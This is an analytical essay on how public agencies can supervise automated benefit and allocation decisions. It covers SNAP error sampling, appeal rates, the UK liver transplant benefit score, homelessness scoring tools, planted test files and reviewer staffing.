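SNAP has used random samples for decades. The federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*, requires each state to draw one sample from households that receive benefits and another from refusals, suspensions and terminations. A large state must normally review at least 2,400 cases a year from the first group and 800 from the second. Staff can't swap an awkward case for an easier one. For households on benefits, auditors interview the family again and collect new information to find mistakes that aren't visible in the file. The US Department of Agriculture then rechecks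 about half of the states' cases, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*.

The second sample shows how often decisions to refuse, suspend or end benefits are wrong, a figure most welfare systems lack. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 17% of these decisions were wrong in the 2023 financial year. The share rises to 44.5% when unclear notices, missed deadlines and other procedural faults are included. The national figure was 43.8% the following year, and USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) shows that states ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia.

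Random review does almost nothing for people outside the sample unless the agency acts on the mistakes it finds. In the table, random review leaves slightly more mistakes than no review. It helps when an official traces a mistake to its cause and the agency then reopens every other case with the same cause. Measuring the problem is not enough, since decades of sampling haven't made SNAP's refusals reliable.

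### Letting software approve but not refuse

Some people would let software approve claims on its own but leave every refusal to a person. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) adopts only the second half of this rule, for humanitarian aid. Its program ranks households in a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own", and a person also makes the final decision on who gets help. Nowak has so far trained the program only on an invented population. WISeR, the Medicare pilot, is closer to the full rule because its contractors may approve automatically but need a clinician to refuse.

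The case for the rule is that a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful grant. The rule also saves time, since most claims in many programs are straightforward approvals. In the table, the reviewer opens 200 files instead of 1,000 and cuts wrongful refusals from 20 to 10.

When a person reviews only refusals, wrongful grants rise from 30 to 37, because she never sees the original 30 and adds 7 by overturning correct refusals. Applicants who learn what the software approves can also shape their claims to fit, knowing that nobody will check them. Some honest recipients also have to repay money they received because of the agency's mistakes. SNAP agencies make claims against households that received more than they should have, according to the federal payment-accuracy page on the *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. A family that has already spent the money on food may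 struggle to return it.

The agency can limit these costs by checking a random sample of approvals. It also has to count underpayments and delays as refusals. If the software approves £40 a week for a claimant who is due £90, it has refused her £50 a week, and a claimant whose claim waits in the queue for two months gets nothing in the meantime.

The reviewer sees only claims that the software declined to approve, so she may come to treat a referral as evidence against the claimant, much as Dutch officials did with families who had high risk scores. Mixing in some claims that the software would have approved, without telling her which they are, would make that habit harder to form and easier to detect.

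The rule also assumes that the agency can pay everyone who qualifies, so it doesn't work for a fixed supply such as donor kidneys.

### Waiting for people to ask

Review on request costs the least, and it has one advantage over all the other rules because the claimant can give the reviewer information that the software didn't have. For example, she can say that the payslip is in the file under her maiden name, or that the job on her record belongs to somebody else.

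Few people appeal refusals. In Medicare Advantage, patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of refused requests for advance approval in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* puts the total number of refusals at 4.1 million, so about 3.6 million were not appealed.

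Newer figures are a little less striking. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that appeals, which were still rare, reversed 67% of contested refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces.

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from the reversal rate that most of the 3.6 million unchallenged refusals were wrong. Some refusals are reversed because a doctor sends in a missing document, so the original decision may have been reasonable. If we count every reversal as a mistake and assume that all the unchallenged refusals were right, about 9% of refusals in 2024 were wrong. If the unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as the contested ones, the figure was about 81%. We can't narrow that range using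 appeals alone, but checking a few hundred randomly chosen unchallenged refusals against the patients' records would give a fairly good estimate.

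## What changes when there is not enough for everyone?

A housing office with 100 flats and 1,000 applicants can't reverse a wrongful refusal without refusing somebody else, whereas a Medicare Advantage insurer can. If software ranks the applicants and a reviewer moves ten of them above the cutoff, the ten who were just above it no longer get flats. Nobody opens those ten applicants' files, and they may never learn that they nearly got a flat.

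When there is not enough for everyone, each approval leaves less for other applicants. Overriding the AI's decision helps only if the person who moves up has a stronger claim than the person who moves down. The reviewer often can't tell, because she has a complaint from one applicant and nothing from the other.

Reviewing only complaints makes this worse, because the ten people who move up may do so only because they have determined caseworkers, and the ten who lose their flats may simply not have complained.

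Togo's Novissi aid programme shows the same effect in its error rates. It used mobile phone data to look for the poorest 29% of households. According to Nowak, only 47% of the rural households it selected were in that group, and it reached only 47% of the group. The two figures match because the programme chose as many households as it was trying to reach, so each one it chose by mistake took the place of one it should have helped. Nowak's comparison also shows that doing better is hard, since a detailed means test would still have missed about 37% of the poorest households and required a national register that Togo didn't have.

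### Who comes first?

Even with perfect information, an agency has to decide what puts one person ahead of another. If four patients could use the same donated liver, knowing exactly how long each would live would not determine who should get it.

| Patient | Years left without a transplant | Years left with one | Years gained | Months waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
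| Beth | 1 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Carol | 6 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| Dina | 5 | 10 | 5 | 30 |

Asha has the greatest need, Beth would gain the most from the liver, Carol would live longest with it, and Dina has waited longest. A lottery would give each of them a one-in-four chance. A reviewer could check every number in the table and still not know who should get the liver.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, sets out the trade-offs between three ways of ranking patients for a liver transplant. Ranking by need keeps deaths on the waiting list low, but the sickest patients may not live as long after the operation. Ranking by expected survival after the operation gets the most years of life from each liver, but leaves more of the sickest patients to die. Ranking by benefit is a compromise, but benefit is the hardest of the three to measure. Most countries have traditionally relied on urgency,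 partly because survival after a transplant is difficult to predict, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains.

Waiting time is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but it favours people whose doctors put them on the list early. A lottery can't favour articulate people or their friends, but it could give the liver to Carol, who can wait, while Asha dies.

The agency must also decide how strictly to apply its ranking. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares serving each category in strict order with giving each a fixed share. Suppose the 1,000 applicants for 100 flats are 60 families, 160 older people and 780 others. In strict order, every family gets a flat, each older person has a 25% chance of getting one of the remaining 40, and the others have no chance. If the agency reserves 50 flats for families,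 30 for older people and 20 for everyone else, the chances are about 83%, 19% and 3%.

A strict priority order can also create gaps between groups that the rule does not use to set priority. Moon and Guha used shelter data from a large North American city and assumed that families came before single adults. With homes for only 5% of people in shelters, 5.5% of refugee claimants would get one, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. An official might ignore a gap of about one percentage point, but someone in the shelter could fairly describe it as refugee claimants having a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of homes for families and 30% for single adults cut that relative advantage to 13%.

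The paradox in the title is that a policy meant to help the neediest can leave people feeling more unequal, especially when supplies are very short. But Moon and Guha didn't ask anyone in a shelter how they felt, and the ratio between two chances can change a lot when one of them is tiny. In one of their examples, chances of 40% and 1% become 41% and 2%, so the gap stays the same but the ratio falls by about half. Fixed shares also narrow the gap by housing some single adults before some families, which is an improvement only if families shouldn't always come first.

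### Britain's liver score

Before 2018, the local transplant centre was offered a liver first and gave it to its sickest suitable patient, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national ranking of patients for livers from donors who die after a brain injury, which make up about half the supply. Officials had used a simulation to compare ranking patients by need, by survival after transplant and by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

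The scheme's Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It estimates how long the patient would live with the donor's liver and without it, and the patient with the biggest difference gets the first offer. But the score counts only the next five years. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues say this is because longer-term data is scarce.

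If we stop counting at five years in the table above, Beth's gain falls from 11 years to 4, Asha's falls only to 4.5, and Carol and Dina gain nothing. Asha now gets the liver, so a rule meant to reward benefit ends up ranking patients by need. Narayanan and colleagues think much the same happened in the real scheme. Most groups had a predicted survival of about four and a half years with a transplant, so the ranking depended mainly on how soon patients would die without one.

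This is why age mattered so much. When researchers applied the score to patients assessed in Edinburgh, the typical prediction for people aged 60 or over was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 with one. For people aged 25 to 49, it was 861 days without and 1,573 with. The older group's typical score was therefore nearly twice as high, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease.

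NHS figures reported in 2023 showed that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60, according to TechInformed. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info, so the score can't explain the whole difference.

It is also unclear how much a longer horizon would help younger patients. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates that a transplant adds 6.4 years for patients aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 4.9 for those under 30. Its estimates leave out survival beyond a certain time, so they probably understate the gain for the youngest. Still, the figures don't support the claim that younger patients always benefit more.

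The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had discovered by accident that the score would determine when she got a liver. Her doctors knew little about the score and couldn't override it, and she had no way to appeal. She used an online calculator built by a surgeon to work out how much her age counted against her.

One specialist was wrong to tell the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get a liver, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. But we can't tell from those totals whether younger patients waited too long.

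A case review would have done little for Meredith, since the program had apparently calculated her score as intended. Moving her up would have displaced another patient without helping other young adults. Somebody had to question the five-year limit itself. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

### What the overseers saw

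A committee monitored the scheme from the start, mostly by looking at results for the whole waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before 2018, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterwards the figure varied between 6% and 12%. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly. An overseer could find these results acceptable without noticing that one age group was waiting longer, or learning what the wait was like. One patient quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, waited over three years and was too ill to work by the second year.

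The overseers did find other faults. In September 2019, an untested software change altered which patients appeared in the rankings, and staff removed it eight days later. More seriously, the score predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it, so cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant took more than four years to fix this problem, updating the calculation in October 2022.

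A wider review followed. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, its draft proposed ranking patients by need, no longer using age as an unadjusted factor, and giving patients a score calculator and a way to appeal. The charity, which represents people with a liver disease often diagnosed between the ages of 20 and 39, welcomed these ideas but complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and named Ian Rowe, who had co-written published criticism of the score, as one of two people leading the changes. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the benefit score.

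If the new rule moves younger patients up, it will move older ones down, and some of them may die waiting.

### Who should set the rule?

For livers, a group of specialists advises and senior NHS staff make the final decision. Doctors are the right people to estimate survival, but they have no special authority to decide whether a year of a young person's life should count for more than a year of an older person's, or whether years of severe illness on the waiting list should count at all. Narayanan and colleagues would accept a rule that maximises years of life only if it came from a democratic process. They also warn that public participation takes time. The United States spent a decade designing a new kidney ranking while a far worse one stayed in use.

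Political pressure can change how scarce organs are allocated. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Children had been behind adults in the queue, and urgently ill children had waited about five times as long. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) credits pressure from doctors, families and Parliament for the change, and reports that it should increase children's heart transplants by a third.

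A working group had considered the problem more than a year earlier and worried that redesigning the whole system would take too long to help children already waiting (Pettit, 2025). The case for the quick change is strong, but the change will delay transplants for some adults, and nobody yet knows which ones. People who don't know they will lose out usually can't campaign against a change. Whoever sets the rule should therefore hear from every group on the list and publish an estimate of who would wait longer.

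### Scoring homeless people

American cities have far more homeless people than subsidised homes. From 2013, many of them ranked people with a questionnaire, the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). A worker asked about matters such as health, drug use, violence and trouble with the police, and added up the points. In the second version, a single adult with at least 8 points out of 17 was a candidate for permanent housing with support.

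In 2019, Wilkey and colleagues at C4 Innovations found that white people tended to score higher on the survey in communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation, analysed more than 130,000 surveys from Los Angeles and found that Black and Latino people received lower scores than white people. A gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the groups might face different dangers. But the survey asks people to tell a stranger about drug use or arrests, and those with the most reason to distrust officials may keep quiet and score lower as a result.

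Caseworkers can influence the result because they conduct the interview. A worker might wait until the client trusts her, explain what a question means, or repeat the survey after a bad month. Pelle Tracey and Patricia Garcia studied how staff mediate between clients and these rankings in *Intermediation* (2024). Such workarounds may correct a score that was too low, but they also lower the ranking of someone whose caseworker followed the script. A manager can't tell from the scores which clients had this help.

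Los Angeles worked with university researchers on a replacement, the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. They linked people's answers to public records of later crises, such as hospital stays and time in jail, to see which questions predicted harm. They also aimed to reduce the racial gaps. This is better than adding up points that nobody has tested, though jail records also reflect whom the police arrest.

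Evidence from Pittsburgh suggests that a fairer score may not be enough to make housing decisions fairer. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) studied Allegheny County's switch from the VI-SPDAT to a tool that estimates risk from county data. Black and white clients had similar scores under the new tool, and housing decisions followed the scores more closely, but the racial gap in who got housing did not shrink. The researchers attribute this to a backup questionnaire for people with little data and to eligibility conditions, such as being a veteran or chronically homeless, both of which an overseer would have missed by examining only the new score.

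Language models could read a whole case file instead of counting answers. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), Pokharel and colleagues asked several models to rank real people seeking homelessness services. The rankings changed when the same model repeated the task, and they differed between models and from those of the official scoring systems. In simple comparisons of two people, the models' choices were broadly similar to those of members of the public.

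The researchers used models they could run locally to protect confidential files, so newer models may be more consistent. But consistency wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that when an agency asks a model who most deserves a flat, the model has to weigh illness against children or years on the street, using weights nobody has voted on. It would be safer to have the model find the facts in each file and then apply a published ranking rule to them.

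### Safeguards for a fixed supply

Before an override takes effect, the office could show the reviewer the file of the person who would lose out, so that she can compare the two claims. But she may compare the wrong things, such as which applicant seems more likeable, or become too reluctant to correct a real mistake. Removing names and photographs would help. For organs, it may be impossible to identify one person who would lose out, because the ranking changes with each donor.

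Requiring a reason for every override lets an auditor check whether similar people get similar treatment. But it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, which is partly why Polish job centre clerks almost never changed their program's results. An office can reduce the pressure to agree by also asking reviewers for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agreed with the ranking.

A doctor or caseworker naturally advocates for her own client, so someone else should decide on exceptions. American transplant hospitals can ask a National Liver Review Board for a higher score if the standard one understates a patient's urgency, according to *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* by UNOS, the non-profit network that has long coordinated American transplants. Reviewers can still be inconsistent. UNOS (2025) recorded a complaint that a patient on two hospitals' lists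 could receive a different exception score at each.

Committees can also be prejudiced. In the early 1960s, a largely lay committee in Seattle chose which patients would receive scarce kidney dialysis, and its members considered factors including income and churchgoing. A committee today would need published criteria that exclude such factors. A committee would also know less about a patient than her own doctor. In Britain, local doctors still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some patients whom the national score disadvantages.

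Lotteries suit near-ties, where the difference between two scores is smaller than the likely error in either. Suppose 90 applicants clearly qualify for the 100 flats and another 40 are too close to separate. Drawing lots for the last ten flats gives each of the 40 a 25% chance, and no caseworker can improve an applicant's odds by arguing for an extra point. The liver scheme already uses chance similarly, randomly sending about 10% of the livers that reach its main adult ranking to patients with less common conditions, whom the benefit score doesn't cover.

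Moon and Guha note that lotteries may be ethically or politically unacceptable when some people's needs are much more acute. This is a good reason to restrict lotteries to people whose needs look about equal. Someone has to decide how close counts as a tie, and the applicant just outside the group will still feel cheated. But she has missed a 25% chance of a flat, whereas under a strict cut-off she could have missed out on the flat itself by one point.

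## How can a supervision regime be designed?

A benefits agency has the most control over its software before it buys any. Once it has paid a supplier and retrained its staff, it has strong reasons to keep even a bad system running. So supervision should begin with the decision about whether to use the software at all.

### Before the first decision

Green doubts that reviewers can make up for a bad algorithm, and proposes "institutional oversight". The agency first has to justify its plans in writing, with evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public or an elected body then has to approve the plans before the agency can go ahead.

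Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far testing shows the algorithm can be trusted. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, software can do most of the deciding, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In between, people should decide by default, using the algorithm only if research shows it improves their decisions. Software could therefore compare a Medicaid recipient's recorded hours with the required 80, but an official should normally judge whether someone's pain prevents her from working.

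Green suggests testing the human review through quick online experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the algorithm. A benefits agency might give 20 caseworkers 50 old claims each, along with the software's advice, after specialists have established the right answers. At half an hour a claim, this would take 500 hours of staff time, a small amount for a system that will decide 120,000 claims a year. Green wrote in 2022 that no policy required such a test. Langer, Lazar and Baum write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple for regulators but may not work, while testing overseers in many different settings takes a lot of resources.

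Green models the public stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded, as they already do for new regulations.

Public approval takes time. Suppose a supplier promises that its software would prevent 200 wrongful refusals a month. If the supplier is right, six months of hearings would allow 1,200 wrongful refusals that the software would have prevented. The agency could test the promise during the hearings by running the software in the background while officials continue to decide claims. A council can't vote on every update, but it could approve limits within which the agency may change the software, and require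 a new vote if the software takes on a new role.

The other danger is capture, where the people being supervised gain control of the process. The agency writes the case for its own project, probably with the supplier's data. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that formal rulemaking starts only after an agency has finalised its plans, and that 30 days may be too short to comment on a system that took years to develop. They want claimants to have formal powers, at least to demand information from the agency and its contractors, and to be paid fairly for this work without losing benefits. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a proposal to give auditors and review panels fixed terms, so that they don't grow too close to the organisations they check.

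Good evidence supports Green's first stage, since many studies have found that reviewers miss the software's mistakes. The second stage depends more on a view about who should make these choices in a democracy. Green calls robust public participation an open challenge.

In New Zealand, the Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, last reviewed in 2026, requires officials to assess accuracy and bias before they automate a decision about someone's support. They must also agree in advance how they will carry out and resource monitoring, which makes the monitoring harder to cut later. But the ministry's own officials approve the systems, and the ministry publishes the details afterwards.

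### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They base these conditions on arguments from philosophy, law and psychology, and didn't test them in an experiment. The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so an agency that denies a reviewer any of them has little right to blame her when a decision harms a claimant.

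Two guides help turn the conditions into working rules. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lets EU institutions assess their own arrangements. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote the other for American benefits agencies. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, published it with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub.

Reviewers need the power to change the outcome, so their overrides should take effect without a manager's permission, and managers should question a sample of their agreements as closely as their overrides. In Poland, according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides of the job centre program, so clerks couldn't safely use the override option on their screens. Having an option they can't really use may also change how people see their role. In an experiment reported in *Don't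 blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than people who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash. The finding concerns how they felt, and doesn't show that they would have caught fewer mistakes.

To check the facts, the reviewer needs the claimant's original documents as well as the software's reading of them, a list of the software's known faults, and permission to phone the claimant or the employer. To protect privacy, the EDPS would hide sensitive data that she doesn't need for the review. The agency should still tell her which factors raised a score, which the Dutch benefits office failed to do.

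For Sterz and colleagues, self-control depends partly on whether the job allows a normal person to keep paying attention, so a supervision regime needs a rule on time. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight work, rotation between tasks, and breaks after distressing decisions. It doesn't include how long a review should take, but an agency can find out by giving reviewers files that contain known mistakes and measuring how many they catch in 10, 20 and 30 minutes.

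Fitting intentions depend partly on pay. A reviewer should earn the same whether she accepts or overrides the AI's decision, with no bonus for speed or money saved. The same should apply to her employer, so a contractor should not be paid for each refusal, as happens under WISeR. Sterz and colleagues warn about conflicting roles, such as a manager who must prevent unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates. They add that a duty to explain overrides can make reviewers more careful or deter them from overriding at all. Some people may override good decisions just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work could encourage better intentions, though no job design will stop someone who wants to do harm.

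### Where the two guides differ

The EDPS checklist mostly covers the reviewer's daily work, while Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give claimants and their advocates a much larger role, starting with the first discussion of whether to use AI. To handle a growing caseload, the checklist caps each reviewer's workload, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want the number of staff to rise with the number of decisions. An agency needs both, because a cap without new staff only lengthens the queue.

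Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when a lack of timely oversight delays a decision. This presumption would give managers a strong reason to hire enough reviewers. It would also produce some wrongful grants, and it can't work where supply is fixed, as with public housing.

For high-stakes decisions, the checklist calls for at least two people to review each case independently. The second reviewer may simply agree if she can see what the first decided, so it is safer to hide that decision. Each reviewer may also leave the work to the other. When Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on a hiring system, they noticed this risk with its two designated overseers and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

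The guides agree that reviewers shouldn't have to keep correcting a bad system's decisions. In Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's example, software regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Senior staff should fix the software so that caseworkers don't have to adjust every such case. The EDPS similarly thinks a system that needs frequent intervention shouldn't be in use.

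Neither guide shows that agencies following it make fewer mistakes. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice, and the EDPS warns against using its checklist as a formal test of compliance.

### What to measure

An agency can collect most of the following figures from its ordinary records, but each of them can mislead.

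| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | A sudden change in the software or in how staff use it | Good software and inattentive reviewers both produce a low rate |
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | An open file doesn't prove that anyone is reading it |
| Results by group | Worse outcomes for one group of claimants | Small numbers can produce large gaps by chance |
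| Appeal outcomes | The same mistake happening repeatedly | Few people appeal, and hardly anyone appeals a wrongful grant |
| Random sample | How often decisions are wrong | It can miss rare faults |
| Planted cases | Whether reviewers notice known mistakes | Nobody can plant a mistake they haven't thought of |

Supervisors who compare outcomes between groups need enough cases to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. In an example from *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which would count as unfair under the standard in the example. But if seven of the 20 names were drawn at random, three or fewer would be women half the time. The same rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

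The override rate is easy to misread. Police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to an external audit cited by the EDPS. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the checklist, notes that when people almost never override a system, it may be excellent or they may be relying on it too much.

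Suppose two offices each review 10,000 decisions and override about 110 of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions by the software | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions the reviewers correct | 60 | 100 |
| Correct decisions they spoil | 50 | 9 |
| Total overrides | 110 | 109 |
| Mistakes left | 90 | 909 |

Offices A and B have almost identical override rates, but Office B leaves ten times as many mistakes uncorrected. To detect this difference, a manager could secretly add 100 files with known mistakes to each office's queue. Office A's reviewers would catch about 60 and Office B's about 10.

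Airports already test security screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed them. The European Data Protection Supervisor thinks this keeps people alert and helps them learn. It may also counter people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. A benefits office could similarly test its reviewers with planted files based on real mistakes found through appeals or random checks, with the names changed. It would have to mark these files in the payment system so that they didn't trigger payments or letters.

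Planted files should include correct decisions too, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by overriding everything. They then measure both figures in the break-even formula, the share of errors that reviewers correct (*r*) and the share of correct decisions that they spoil (*f*). Together with the override rate *o*, these give an estimate of the software's own error rate:

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

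For Office A, *o* is 1.1%, *r* is 60% and *f* is 0.5%, so *p* is about 1%. If a random sample gives a very different estimate of *p*, the planted mistakes are probably easier or harder to spot than the real ones.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which measures a reviewer's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones separately from her willingness to override. The usual measure of that ability is *d*′ = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*f*), where *r* is the percentage of wrong decisions she overrides, *f* is the percentage of correct decisions she overrides, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of planted mistakes and wrongly reverses 5% of correct decisions. Her manager urges her to override more, and the figures rise to 85% and 14%. Her *d*′ barely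 changes, from about 2.2 to 2.1, so she has become more willing to override but no better at judging the files. To improve her judgment, the manager would have to give her better information, more time or more training.

A few planted files give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's accuracy. If she catches 30 out of 40, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, so the office should use early results for feedback, not discipline. Planted files also can't expose a mistake that the managers share. Robodebt's managers wouldn't have planted a file with averaged income as an example of an error, because averaging was their policy. An independent auditor should therefore choose some of the files.

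### When to stop, and which cases to reopen

An agency should decide in advance what would make it suspend the software, because once something goes wrong its managers may want to carry on. Suppose 3% of decisions are normally wrong and the agency checks a random sample of 300 each month, which would contain about nine mistakes. If it investigates whenever it finds 13 or more, it will have a false alarm about one month in eight, but it will have about a 90% chance of noticing a doubled error rate in the first month. If it waits for 16, false alarms fall to about one month in 50, but it will miss the doubling in the first month more than a quarter of the time. It could reasonably investigate at 13 and suspend at 16.

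Other events should lead to action. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would have senior staff investigate a sudden drop in overrides. DLA Piper argues that when appeals repeatedly succeed, the organisation should fix the cause as well as the individual cases. If reviewers start missing most of the planted mistakes, the agency should stop relying on their review to protect people from wrongful refusals. If a tribunal finds the method unlawful, as Terry Carney did with Robodebt in 2017, the agency should stop using it at once unless a higher court allows it to continue.

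The EDPS would also give reviewers "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt the entire system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a fault affecting many cases. Colleen Taylor, the Centrelink officer who warned her managers about false debts, had no such power. An agency worried about needless stoppages could limit a reviewer's halt to one working day, during which a senior official outside the project decides what to do.

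Stopping the software entirely could leave claimants without money, so it is usually better to suspend refusals, cuts and debt demands first and let it go on approving claims, unless the fault lies in the approvals. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to be able to return quickly to a process run entirely by people. Staff will manage this only if they practise, and the EDPS checklist includes regular tests of how well they decide without the software.

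New Zealand's standard requires officials to correct a fault as soon as practicable or bring people back into the decision. Until the fault is corrected, the manager responsible for the process must accept "all risks involved". This makes the manager answerable, but claimants may go without money in the meantime, so a firm deadline would protect them better.

After finding the cause of an error, the agency should reopen earlier decisions affected by the same cause. Suppose it randomly samples 900 of the 27,000 decisions it made over three months and finds six people whose payslips the software misread after an update. About 180 people probably have the same problem, and correcting only the six would leave about 174 without money they are owed. The agency can use its logs to find them, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend notifying everyone potentially affected, including by post.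 It should also pay them what it owes. If the mistake was in the claimant's favour and she acted honestly, there is a good case for correcting future payments without reclaiming past overpayments.

### How many reviewers?

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month. Its software sends 1,000 of them to a person for review, and the agency picks another 300 at random from the rest. If each review takes 30 minutes, the work takes 650 hours a month. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for this after training, meetings and leave, the agency needs six reviewers.

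A duty to review every refusal would roughly double the number of files reviewers have to read. If the software refuses 2,000 claims a month and about 450 of these are already among the 1,300 files under review, the reviewers would have another 1,550 to read.

| What people review | Reviews a month | Hours | Reviewers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routed and random cases | 1,300 | 650 | 6 |
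| Routed and random cases, and every refusal | 2,850 | 1,425 | 12 |
| The same, with a second reviewer for each refusal | 4,850 | 2,425 | 21 |
| Every decision | 10,000 | 5,000 | 42 |

Reviewing the extra refusals takes 775 hours a month, which costs about £19,000 at £25 an hour. If 5% of them are wrong and reviewers correct half of those, 39 people a month get what they should have had, at about £500 each. If the reviewers also reverse 4% of the correct refusals, they create 59 wrongful grants. The review is probably worthwhile for someone about to lose her home, but it may not be for a small one-off payment.

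Six reviewers have 720 hours in total, which leaves 70 to spare. Giving each reviewer ten planted files would use 30 of the spare hours. The table leaves out appeals, which need separate staff who can question the reviewers' decisions.

If the agency hires three reviewers to do the work of six, each file gets less than 17 minutes. Managers can weaken review this way without ordering it, just by leaving posts empty. The agency should therefore publish the time per case alongside the number of reviews.

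### What a small agency could leave out

The research on reviewers and auditors is enough to justify testing reviewers, showing them the original evidence and using independent auditors. But the half-hour review, the sample of 300 and the threshold of 16 mistakes for suspension are judgment calls, and an agency should change them as it learns from its own results.

The EDPS accepts a lighter approach where the risk is lower. A small agency's system can still be high-risk, though, because an office that handles 200 claims a month can leave someone homeless.

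Such an office does not need routing software. At 30 minutes each, 200 claims take 100 hours, so one official can read them all. She will probably do better to decide the claims herself and use software to find documents or check sums, since reviewing finished decisions could add more mistakes than it removes. She would learn very little from monthly statistics. The checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate, which would be 20 claims here, and if 3% of decisions are wrong, a sample of that size will contain no mistakes in more than half of months.

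If the office can't afford its own auditor and set of planted cases, it could also share them with other small agencies, or rely on a larger agency's tests if both use the same software for the same benefit. Each agency would still need its own record of decisions, a named person who can switch the software off, and a way for claimants to reach someone with the power to change the result. In an office with only one reviewer, the person who can change the result has to come from outside.
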